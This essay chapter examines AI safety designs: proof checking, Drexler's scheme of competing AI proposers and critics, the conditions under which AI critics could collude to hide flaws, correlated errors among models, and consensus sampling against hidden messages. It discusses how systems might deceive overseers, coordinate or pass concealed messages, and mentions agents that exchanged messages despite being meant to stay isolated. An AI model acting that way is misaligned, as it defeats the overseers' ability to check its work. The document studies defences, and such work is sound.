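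Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the proof checker catches anything they make up. This applies davidad's principle to an ordinary programming tool.

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, programmers had already written tests that feed the libraries large numbers of random inputs, and Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points would not crash under the stated conditions, and a separate program checked the proofs. The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of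 Linux.

The modelling step was fairly easy in this case because people had already decided what to test, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. For other properties, Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first define how the software should behave, and that its designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a good specification helps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of several programs containing 21 known bugs in total. When the model attempted informal proofs that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs. When researchers also supplied the rules that the code was supposed to obey, the model found all 21. Some of this improvement probably came from hints about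 where to look, since the rules were connected with known bugs. Even so, the model missed more than half of the bugs when it had to work out for itself what "correct" meant.

AI can also help with models and specifications, and davidad's original design assigned it much of this work. But a mistake there has different consequences from a bad cut in the heater's proof. If an AI writes into the island's model that the probability of losses never exceeds one third, the checker will accept that figure whether it is right, careless or malicious. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and the programme is paying for tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also lists as an open question how much AI systems that may not be reliable or well-intentioned can help people.

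## Drexler's proposal to ask several AI systems for plans

Davidad's plan requires a formal model of whatever the AI will affect, and nobody has one for most large projects. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would rely on rivalry between AI systems instead. People would ask several systems for plans, have other systems look for flaws, and choose among the plans that survive. They wouldn't have to trust any single system, as long as the systems didn't all work together to deceive them.

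### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does one kind of task and then stops, as a translation program does at the end of a text. The collection can still be general if one of the services develops new ones. When someone needs a kind of engineering design that no existing system can produce, the development service builds and tests a system for it. Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services".

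Fast methods tend to suit only one kind of input, and Drexler's collection of specialised programs would give a general optimiser a way around this. The collection would accept problems from any field but use a specialised program for each search, so designing a computer chip and planning the synthesis of a molecule would involve different methods. Drexler doesn't show that the service that builds these programs could find a fast method for every problem, and the limits on worst cases would still apply to whatever it built.

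His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides the work on a large project into four jobs:

- AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems.
- Specialised systems carry out the plan in steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
- Other systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with regulations, and report to people, who can then change the plan.

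Drexler calls this an "agency architecture", as in "space agency", because human organisations already divide up large projects in much the same way. Drexler adds in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that dividing the labour doesn't limit the systems' abilities, since a very powerful model could fill any of the roles. A general optimiser could therefore work as a proposer or a critic. Davidad's architecture separates similar jobs but relies on proofs, whereas Drexler's relies on criticism.

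### A vaccine factory, from request to revision

Drexler mentions building a factory and developing a drug as suitable tasks. Suppose a health ministry wants a factory that can make 50 million doses of vaccine a year, built within three years for at most $400 million.

An AI system first discusses the request with officials. In Drexler's outline for engineering design, one layer of software turns conversation, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description, and another turns that description into a technical specification. If officials request a vaccine factory, the system might ask whether the factory has to be able to switch to a different vaccine during an epidemic, even if nobody has mentioned this.

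Several proposers then work separately. Each generates designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and returns its best one. Critics examine the results:

| Plan | Cost | Time | Doses a year | What the critics find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New factory at the port | $380 million | 34 months | 60 million | The site floods, and raising it would cost another $15 million |
| Conversion of a penicillin plant | $210 million | 20 months | 50 million | Shared air ducts could carry penicillin into the vaccine and cause allergic reactions |
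| Two small factories inland | $390 million | 30 months | 50 million | Nothing serious |

The second proposer finds no room for separate ducts and withdraws its plan. The first adds the $15 million. The officials must now choose between ten million more doses and a second site that keeps working if the first one burns down. Drexler wants an AI to discard a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some, and to leave the remaining choice to people rather than settle it by reducing everything to one number.

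The officials choose the two small factories. One system orders equipment, another schedules the builders, and a third plans the test batches. None of them can change the overall plan or spend more than its share. In the ninth month, a monitoring system reports that the water purifiers will arrive ten weeks late, and the officials ask the proposers how to make up the time. Sensible plans always include ways to revise them, so Drexler expects no particular difficulty in getting such a system to accept corrections. This seems right as long as the monitors report the delay.

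The ministry must also be careful how it rewards the proposers. Suppose a good plan, honestly described, has a 50% chance of being chosen and would be worth 10 points if built. A worse plan with a misleading description has a 90% chance and would be worth 8. If proposers earn points only for factories that get built, the honest plan has an expected reward of 5 and the misleading one 7.2. Drexler would instead score advice by how well it works if people follow it. The honest plan then gets 10 and the misleading one 8, and a proposer gains nothing by making its plan more likely to be chosen.

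One way to apply this rule is to leave rejected plans out of a proposer's record instead of counting them as failures. But the rule governs only how the ministry scores its proposers. Drexler warns that if AI developers compete for customers, the market may still favour systems whose advice is appealing but harmful.

### Why an objection counts for more than a vote

If only one of the 20 AI systems notices the problem with the air ducts, Drexler's arrangement lets it point to the ducts on the drawings, and an engineer can confirm the problem in minutes. Such an objection works like a certificate, because it may be hard to find but is easy to check. Letting the systems vote would save the ministry effort, but the penicillin plant would then win by 19 votes to one. Those 19 votes would come with no such evidence and wouldn't show that the plan has no flaws.

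Some flaws are harder to demonstrate than a shared duct. If a critic predicts that the port's workers will go on strike in five years, the officials can only judge how plausible this sounds. They also can't drop a plan whenever a critic objects, since a hostile critic could then object to every plan except the one it preferred. Proposers and other critics need a chance to answer, and people have to understand the dispute well enough to decide it.

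Criticism also gives people more influence over the plan than choosing does. A commenter on Drexler's proposal pointed out that picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes, so the AI would decide almost everything else. If people split the same plans into pairs and said which plan in each pair was better, they would convey two billion bits. With 16 plans, picking one conveys four bits and comparing pairs conveys only eight, but a written objection such as "the site floods" can give a proposer much more information than either.

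### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

The proposal fails if the AI critics collude by not reporting a flaw they have found. Drexler listed five pairs of conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a sixth pair, on communication.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| few systems | many systems | Each additional system is another that has to go along |
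| a deception that works if most take part | a deception that fails unless all take part | One honest report is then enough to expose it |
| similar histories and goals | different histories and opposed goals | Similar systems can predict one another more easily and are more likely to want the same thing |
| free communication | a few fixed channels | Systems that can't talk have trouble agreeing on a plan or sharing what they have learned |
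| repeated decisions that the others can see | single decisions that the others mostly can't see | Systems that meet again can reward loyalty and punish betrayal |
| common knowledge of these circumstances | little shared knowledge of them | A system that doesn't know who else is involved can't count on their silence |

A calculation shows how much these conditions depend on each other. Suppose that every critic has noticed a dangerous flaw, and that each has a 20% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. Two critics would both stay silent 64% of the time, but 20 critics would all stay silent only about 1% of the time. If the ministry ignored objections raised by fewer than half of the 20 critics, the deception would succeed 99.7% of the time. If the critics were copies that always made the same decision, it would succeed 80% of the time, however many critics there were.

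Having many critics therefore helps only if one report is enough and the critics don't all decide alike. Systems from different developers will fall between fully independent critics and copies of one system.

Drexler believes that good engineering produces most of the helpful conditions anyway. Using varied proposers and critics makes it more likely that they will find a good plan and catch its flaws. Developers can also use a fixed model with no memory of earlier tasks, so that it makes each decision independently and has no chance to negotiate. During training, they can give each system only the information that its task requires.

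When Drexler presented the argument again online in 2022, he suggested further precautions. One is to give the systems no common clock, so that they can't easily time a joint action. Another is for an auditor to save a system's state and run it many times with different information, to see whether it behaves differently when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

One reader doubted that developers would meet the conditions in practice. Many of the most powerful models learn from much the same text, so they share a great deal of knowledge. Companies deploy models on the internet, where limiting communication is difficult, and one large model may do better than a combination of smaller, more varied ones. Drexler replied that these examples show only that some arrangements fail. He was arguing that some arrangements work, against people who thought collusion was inevitable in all of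 them.

Drexler's logic is correct, but the reader's examples are still evidence against the claim that developers will choose the safer conditions for practical reasons. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, for example, many copies of one model exchanged messages for days, which met several of the conditions that make collusion easier.

### The dispute over very capable systems

Yudkowsky answered Drexler's 2022 version with what he called the standard argument against it. If 20 AI systems are much smarter than the people who set them up, and all of them would gain by cooperating, it is arrogant to expect to make them betray one another. Each could simulate the kinds of system it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. Even if people designed the incentives to prevent this, the systems may think of a strategy that the people didn't.

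A reader asked whether it would help to give some systems the goal of working against the others. Yudkowsky thought that even this might work only if their goals were exact opposites. Suppose two systems each want control of the factory's computers, and deceiving the officials together would give each an even chance of getting it. If control is worth 1 point to a system and anything else is worth 0, deception has an expected value of half a point for each system, while honesty has a value of 0. Deception is no better than honesty only if each system also loses a full point when the other wins. Yudkowsky doubted that present training methods let developers set an AI's goals with anything like this precision.

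Suppose a proposer earns a point when its plan has no flaws, and a critic earns a point when it finds a flaw. Their interests are directly opposed within that game, but if both also care about what happens to the factory afterwards, they could both gain by cooperating. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the systems have goals that extend beyond the game and can predict one another well enough to rely on a joint policy. As with Christiano's genies, they need not share a goal or be copies of each other.

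Drexler's argument assumes that people can build systems for these roles so that at least one will report a deception, because it lacks the motive, knowledge or opportunity to join in. It also assumes that people can control what information the systems receive. He objected to the word "superintelligences" because it suggests minds, whereas a system can be extremely good at prediction or design without wanting anything from the world.

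Drexler also considered the worst case, in which isolated systems work out that others like them exist. He argued that systems clever enough to do this would also work out that some of the others were quite unlike them and had the job of exposing deception, so they should conclude that collusion was too risky. This is a good reply to the worry that copies of one system would conspire. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, since a critic with lasting goals might join the conspiracy it was meant to expose.

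The two also disagreed about the burden of proof. Drexler thought that dismissing a promising approach required "something like a theorem". He cited Christiano, who had written in 2015 that the case for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions, which he might be able to assess if somebody set them out. Christiano had also noticed that fear of collusion led people to reject many otherwise promising ideas. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He wrote that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would certainly contain a traitor, but that what matters is which systems people can actually produce with current methods.

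I think Drexler is right that the lack of an argument against his approach is a reason to investigate it. But before a ministry hands a dangerous project to very capable systems, it needs evidence that its particular arrangement works.

Davidad took a middle position. He found it convincing that people could make collusion very unlikely, but only with large ensembles and careful design. He agreed with Yudkowsky that with only two players, as in a debate between two AI systems, collusion probably becomes almost certain as the systems approach superintelligence. His view depends on large ensembles being varied enough for a joint policy to break down. He also preferred to give AI systems tasks that leave them little means of coordinating, such as choosing where a solver should divide a range.

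Yudkowsky also objected that an AI critic that looks for deception has to be good at thinking about deception and other minds. He considered it safer, though still probably fatal, to build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. Planning the vaccine factory this way would mean giving up the critics that are best at detecting a misleading plan.

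Drexler has since explained why he doesn't expect AI systems to have the lasting goals that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of essays, he accepts that systems which persistently pursued unlimited goals would try to gain resources and preserve themselves. But he argues that animals evolved a drive to survive because those without it died out, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do their tasks. He considers dangerous goals a result of design choices, not of intelligence itself. This is a reason to expect many safe systems, but it doesn't guarantee that every group of critics will include one, and the essay reports no test of a group that had something to gain by colluding.

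*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, presents his work as a description of what people could build, not quite a forecast or a recommendation. One commenter on the guide complained that Drexler ignores important questions even when others raise them.

### The cost of many proposers and critics

A commenter on Drexler's 2023 proposal guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single system. The total would fall in that range if, for example, ten proposers each needed 24 hours on one computer and ten critics each spent two hours on every plan. The plans would take 240 computer-hours and the hundred reviews another 200, for a total of 440, about 18 times as much as one plan. Doubling the number of both proposers and critics would nearly triple this total, because it would quadruple the number of reviews.

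If one plan costs $2,000, as some of OpenAI's proofs did, the whole procedure costs about $37,000, which hardly matters for a factory worth $400 million. If one plan takes $6.5 million of computing, as the Navier–Stokes proof did, the total is nearly $120 million, and the ministry would have to decide whether the tenth proposer was worth the money.

With enough computers, the plans and the first round of reviews would be ready in 26 hours, so the extra systems add little time. But a team of experts that needs two working days to understand each plan would need 20 days to understand all ten. If critics first eliminate seven plans, the experts need only six days, although they have to trust that the critics eliminated the right ones.

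Waiting a few weeks for a plan is acceptable for a factory that takes years to build, but not for a dispatcher who has to send out vans that morning. For narrow tasks such as driving a car, Drexler sees no harm in using a single agent. Another commenter worried that an open agency would be too slow to stop a hostile AI. Drexler had argued earlier that people can choose a strategy slowly and still respond fast, because the strategy can include prepared responses. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows for an immediate counterstrike. Prepared responses work for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. In unforeseen emergencies, Drexler expects that people could still choose quickly from a list of good options.

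### Whether the whole is one optimisation process

Each proposer is clearly an optimisation process, since it generates designs and scores them against a specification. The whole arrangement fits the definition less well because its objective changes along the way. The ministry's request didn't mention floods or penicillin, and the officials decided how much a second site was worth only when they had to choose.

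Drexler denies that such an arrangement amounts to a single agent. If the officials distrust one proposer, they can ask its competitor, which they couldn't do with only one system. Rational agents with different goals also don't necessarily act as if they shared an objective, and may even reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one.

Some commenters on the 2023 proposal worried about how the parts would behave together. One pointed out that corporations and ant colonies also have many parts but can stubbornly defend their goals, and that a company of decent people can still do harm. Another expected every part of an open agency to face pressure to get a larger budget, even if each part was mostly well-intentioned.

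The whole system can optimise for something nobody asked for, whether or not it counts as an agent. Suppose that after every project the ministry keeps the half of its proposers whose plans the officials liked best, and replaces the rest with variations on the winners. Only about one in a thousand lines of proposers would survive ten rounds by luck. The survivors will tend to be persuasive, even though the ministry never asked for persuasive plans and perhaps no proposer is trying to persuade anyone. The critics can correct for this only if they are good at finding the flaws that officials overlook. Selecting proposers by how well their factories work would be safer, but each round would take several years.

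## Whether systems built separately fail separately

AI systems may overlook the same flaw in a plan even if they aren't colluding. Suppose the dispatcher asks three systems for a schedule, and all three use a map that still shows a bridge the town has demolished. Each schedule will send a van over the bridge, and a critic using the same map won't object. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the more often it happens, the less anyone gains by asking several systems. Software engineers were already studying it in human-written programs in the 1980s.

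### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program for the same specification without consulting one another. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the result that most of them give. Estimates of how well this works often assumed that the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input would not make another version more likely to fail on it.

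Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests.

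Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with only 127 expected if their failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

If two programs fail independently, the rate at which they fail together should be the product of their separate failure rates. One program failed on 2,297 of the million inputs and another on 936, so they should have failed together on about two (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000). They failed together on 325. The programmers had studied at different universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain the excess.

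Some students had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. These students forgot about 180. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37, all of which were among the 231.

Identical mistakes were neither necessary nor sufficient for programs to fail together. Four students made the same mistake of comparing angles by comparing their cosines, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers, but this caused programs to fail together on only eight inputs. Other programs failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers can make different mistakes on them.

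### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for its "casual programming process", few acceptance tests and small task. Under the stricter rules of their own experiment, the programmers had removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

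Knight and Leveson answered their critics about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. NASA had led an experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. John Kelly, one of the critics, had worked on that experiment.

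The NASA result makes it hard to blame the 1986 finding on careless students. Stricter methods may well remove more faults, but the critics had no evidence that the remaining faults would cause independent failures.

Even so, voting helped a great deal. On average, a single student program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority of a group of three failed on about 40. The published failure counts imply that a majority would have failed on about one input if the failures had been independent. N-version programming could therefore be expected to improve reliability substantially, but far less than the theory predicted.

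Whether systems fail independently matters most where a failure could kill people. American aviation rules in effect allow critical aircraft systems at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a system for that long. Testing the versions separately and multiplying their failure rates would take less time, but the result is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at this level of reliability.

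### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose each of three AI critics misses 10% of the dangerous flaws in the plans it reads. If they fail independently, all three miss the same flaw 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 30% of each critic's failures come from a shared cause, such as the old map, that affects all three. This cause makes all three fail together in 3% of cases. Each critic also fails for its own reasons in another 7% of cases, and all three do so at once in only 0.07³, or about 0.03%. In total, all three fail together in about 3% of cases, about thirty times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

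For n systems that each fail with probability p, if a share β of each system's failures comes from the shared cause, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

| Critics | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if 30% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0002% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3% |

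The second critic helps a lot, but adding more after the third makes almost no difference. Making the three critics more careful in general doesn't help much either. Halving the failures that each has for its own reasons lowers the total only from 3.03% to just over 3%, while halving the shared failures lowers it to about 1.5%. A new map would therefore help the dispatcher more than seven more critics would.

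Systems can also come to share a fault by passing mistakes to one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, as METR reported the following month. Anyone who relies on separation therefore has to verify it.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. One of their datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and another contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. Good models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

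In the smaller group of models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages cannot be used as β in the formula because they leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

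Some of the agreement may come from flawed questions or answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models had been marked incorrect. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and on six of those seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. When many systems unanimously contradict a checker, someone should review the checker for errors.

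Using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but not by much. In the larger group, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. In the smaller group, sharing a company added only 2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Kim and colleagues suggest that better models may tend to choose the wrong answers that are closest to being right.

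Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure takes into account the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers.

This similarity can make a model a poor judge of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored other models against it. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the judge. A critic that looks for flaws in a plan may do better than a judge that only compares answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

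Proposers may also be too similar. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. The health ministry might therefore consult ten proposers and receive proposals for nearly the same factory.

### Programs written by AI

Researchers returned to Knight and Leveson's question once AI had made it easy to write many versions of a program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, about two-thirds of the pairs of solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would have by chance. The correlation was stronger on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allowed.

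A majority vote among three or five solutions achieved only 43 or 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so the dispatcher can't get independent solutions by telling one model to be creative.

Unlike Kim and Goel, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. Weaker models tended to make the same simple mistakes, which stronger models avoided. However, different solutions from the same strong model still failed on much the same inputs.

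The findings can both be true because they answer different questions. Kim's team asked whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, and Nogueira's asked whether models go wrong on the same inputs. Nogueira's question is closer to what matters for critics, since a flaw gets through if they all miss it, even if they write different things about the plan. But Nogueira's team used models such as GPT-4.1-mini, which were far from the best available in 2026, so it is still unclear whether critics will become more alike as they become more capable. None of these studies isolates the effect of training data, so they don't show how much training critics on different texts would help.

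In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment itself with newer models. They gave the missile specification to 23 models, which ran in five programming tools and wrote in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these made no mistake on a million inputs. The other 21 again failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, with two or more programs failing on 429 inputs rather than the predicted 115.

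Most of the faulty programs failed on the same piece of geometry. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1) fit inside a circle with a radius of 4, but the circle through all three has a radius of 8.5. If the given radius is 5, such a program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

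Using different tools gave little protection against shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared the faulty programs in pairs. Of the 158 pairs whose programs came from different tools, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool.

They still recommend using several versions, because the average number of failures dropped from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not much more than the groups of three. Voting seems to protect well against an occasional bad system but much less against a mistake that many good systems make.

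### Consensus sampling

Votes are easy to count when answers are short, but two long plans will hardly ever match word for word. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare probabilities instead. Their method is meant for dangers that nobody can find by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message in a picture or a well-hidden security hole in a long program. Christiano worried about the same thing when he imagined a genie hiding a message in a valid proof.

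The idea is to distrust any answer that only one system was likely to give, even if it looks harmless. The user has k systems and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without having to know which. She also sets a maximum number of tries, R. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k systems at random and let it produce an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k systems was to produce this answer.
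3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with the resulting probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose the dispatcher has three systems and assumes that two are safe. Systems 1 and 2 usually suggest good schedules, but each has a 1% chance of producing the harmful schedule X. System 3 is hostile and always produces X.

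| Schedule | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 33.3% | 75% |
| B | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| X | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% | 34% | 2.9% |

The chance that a try returns a particular schedule is the chance that a system proposes it times the chance that the algorithm accepts it, which always equals the average of the two lowest probabilities the systems assign to that schedule. Each try therefore returns A with a probability of 25%, X with 1%, and nothing with 74%. With up to four tries, the dispatcher gets A about 67% of the time and X 2.7% of the time, and the algorithm abstains the other 30%. If she had picked a system at random, she would have got X 34% of the time.

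B and C may be excellent schedules, but they are never selected, because only one system would suggest each. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a system that alone finds an excellent schedule might also be the malicious one.

### What the guarantee covers

The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the safest s systems. In the example, that is four times 1%, or 4%. The bound holds because, for any answer, the average of the s lowest probabilities cannot exceed the average over the safe systems. The chance of returning a harmful answer on each try is therefore at most the average risk of the safe systems, and R tries multiply this risk by at most R.

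This holds for any definition of "harmful", even one nobody has written down. It also limits hidden messages. With R tries, the unsafe systems can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 2.3 bits if R is four. That is little more than the one bit Christiano's filter let through.

The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of tries and Z is the chance that a single try returns an answer (26% here). More tries make an answer more likely but weaken the guarantee. Z depends on the safe systems' overlap, meaning how much probability they give to the same answers. If the two safe systems in a group of three overlap by only 20%, the algorithm may abstain up to 35% of the time after ten tries under the guarantee.

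A user can also defeat the purpose of abstaining by asking again. Suppose the dispatcher is more cautious and assumes that only one system is safe. The algorithm accepts an answer only to the extent that all three systems might give it. System 3 never gives A, so the only schedule that can get through is X. Over four tries, X appears less than 4% of the time, as guaranteed, and the algorithm otherwise abstains. But if the dispatcher repeats the request until she gets a schedule, it will be X. The guarantee covers only one request, so people have to be willing to go without an answer.

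Kalai and colleagues tried the method on an image generator. They used 30 prompts, each with two ordinary sources of images and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm returned none of the doctored images, and with up to four tries it never abstained. This confirms that the mechanism works under favourable conditions, since the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Thirty prompts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

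### When safe systems disagree

Low overlap is the main difficulty with long answers. Suppose two safe planners each make 100 choices, picking at random from ten options every time, and share nine of those options. They overlap by 90% on each choice but by only 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, on the whole plan, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. It suits short answers better, such as "yes" or "no", a chemical formula, or a choice from a list like the one Armstrong and O'Rourke give their low-bandwidth oracle.

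A general optimiser could have the same difficulty with a short answer. If two honest optimisers each return one schedule, and they choose different but equally good ones, their answers don't overlap at all. The dispatcher could prevent this by adding constraints until only one schedule is acceptable, as Christiano did with his genies. Two honest and sufficiently capable optimisers would then both return that schedule, though finding it might take much longer.

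The method also requires the user to know how likely each system was to give any particular answer. A language model can calculate this for a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. The calculation is harder for a system that works on a problem for days before answering, since many lines of thought could lead to the same plan.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method to track how likely the systems were to accept rejected answers and to exclude systems identified as unsafe for a particular task.

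Consensus sampling assumes that enough of the systems are safe, though not that they fail independently. A shared fault can leave too few safe systems. If Systems 1 and 2 have the old map, both are likely to send the van over the demolished bridge. The algorithm will readily accept that route and reject the correct one if only System 3 suggests it. Kalai and colleagues hope that developers will find ways to make safe systems overlap more, so that the algorithm abstains less often. Training the systems on the same material might achieve this, but it could also give them the same mistakes.
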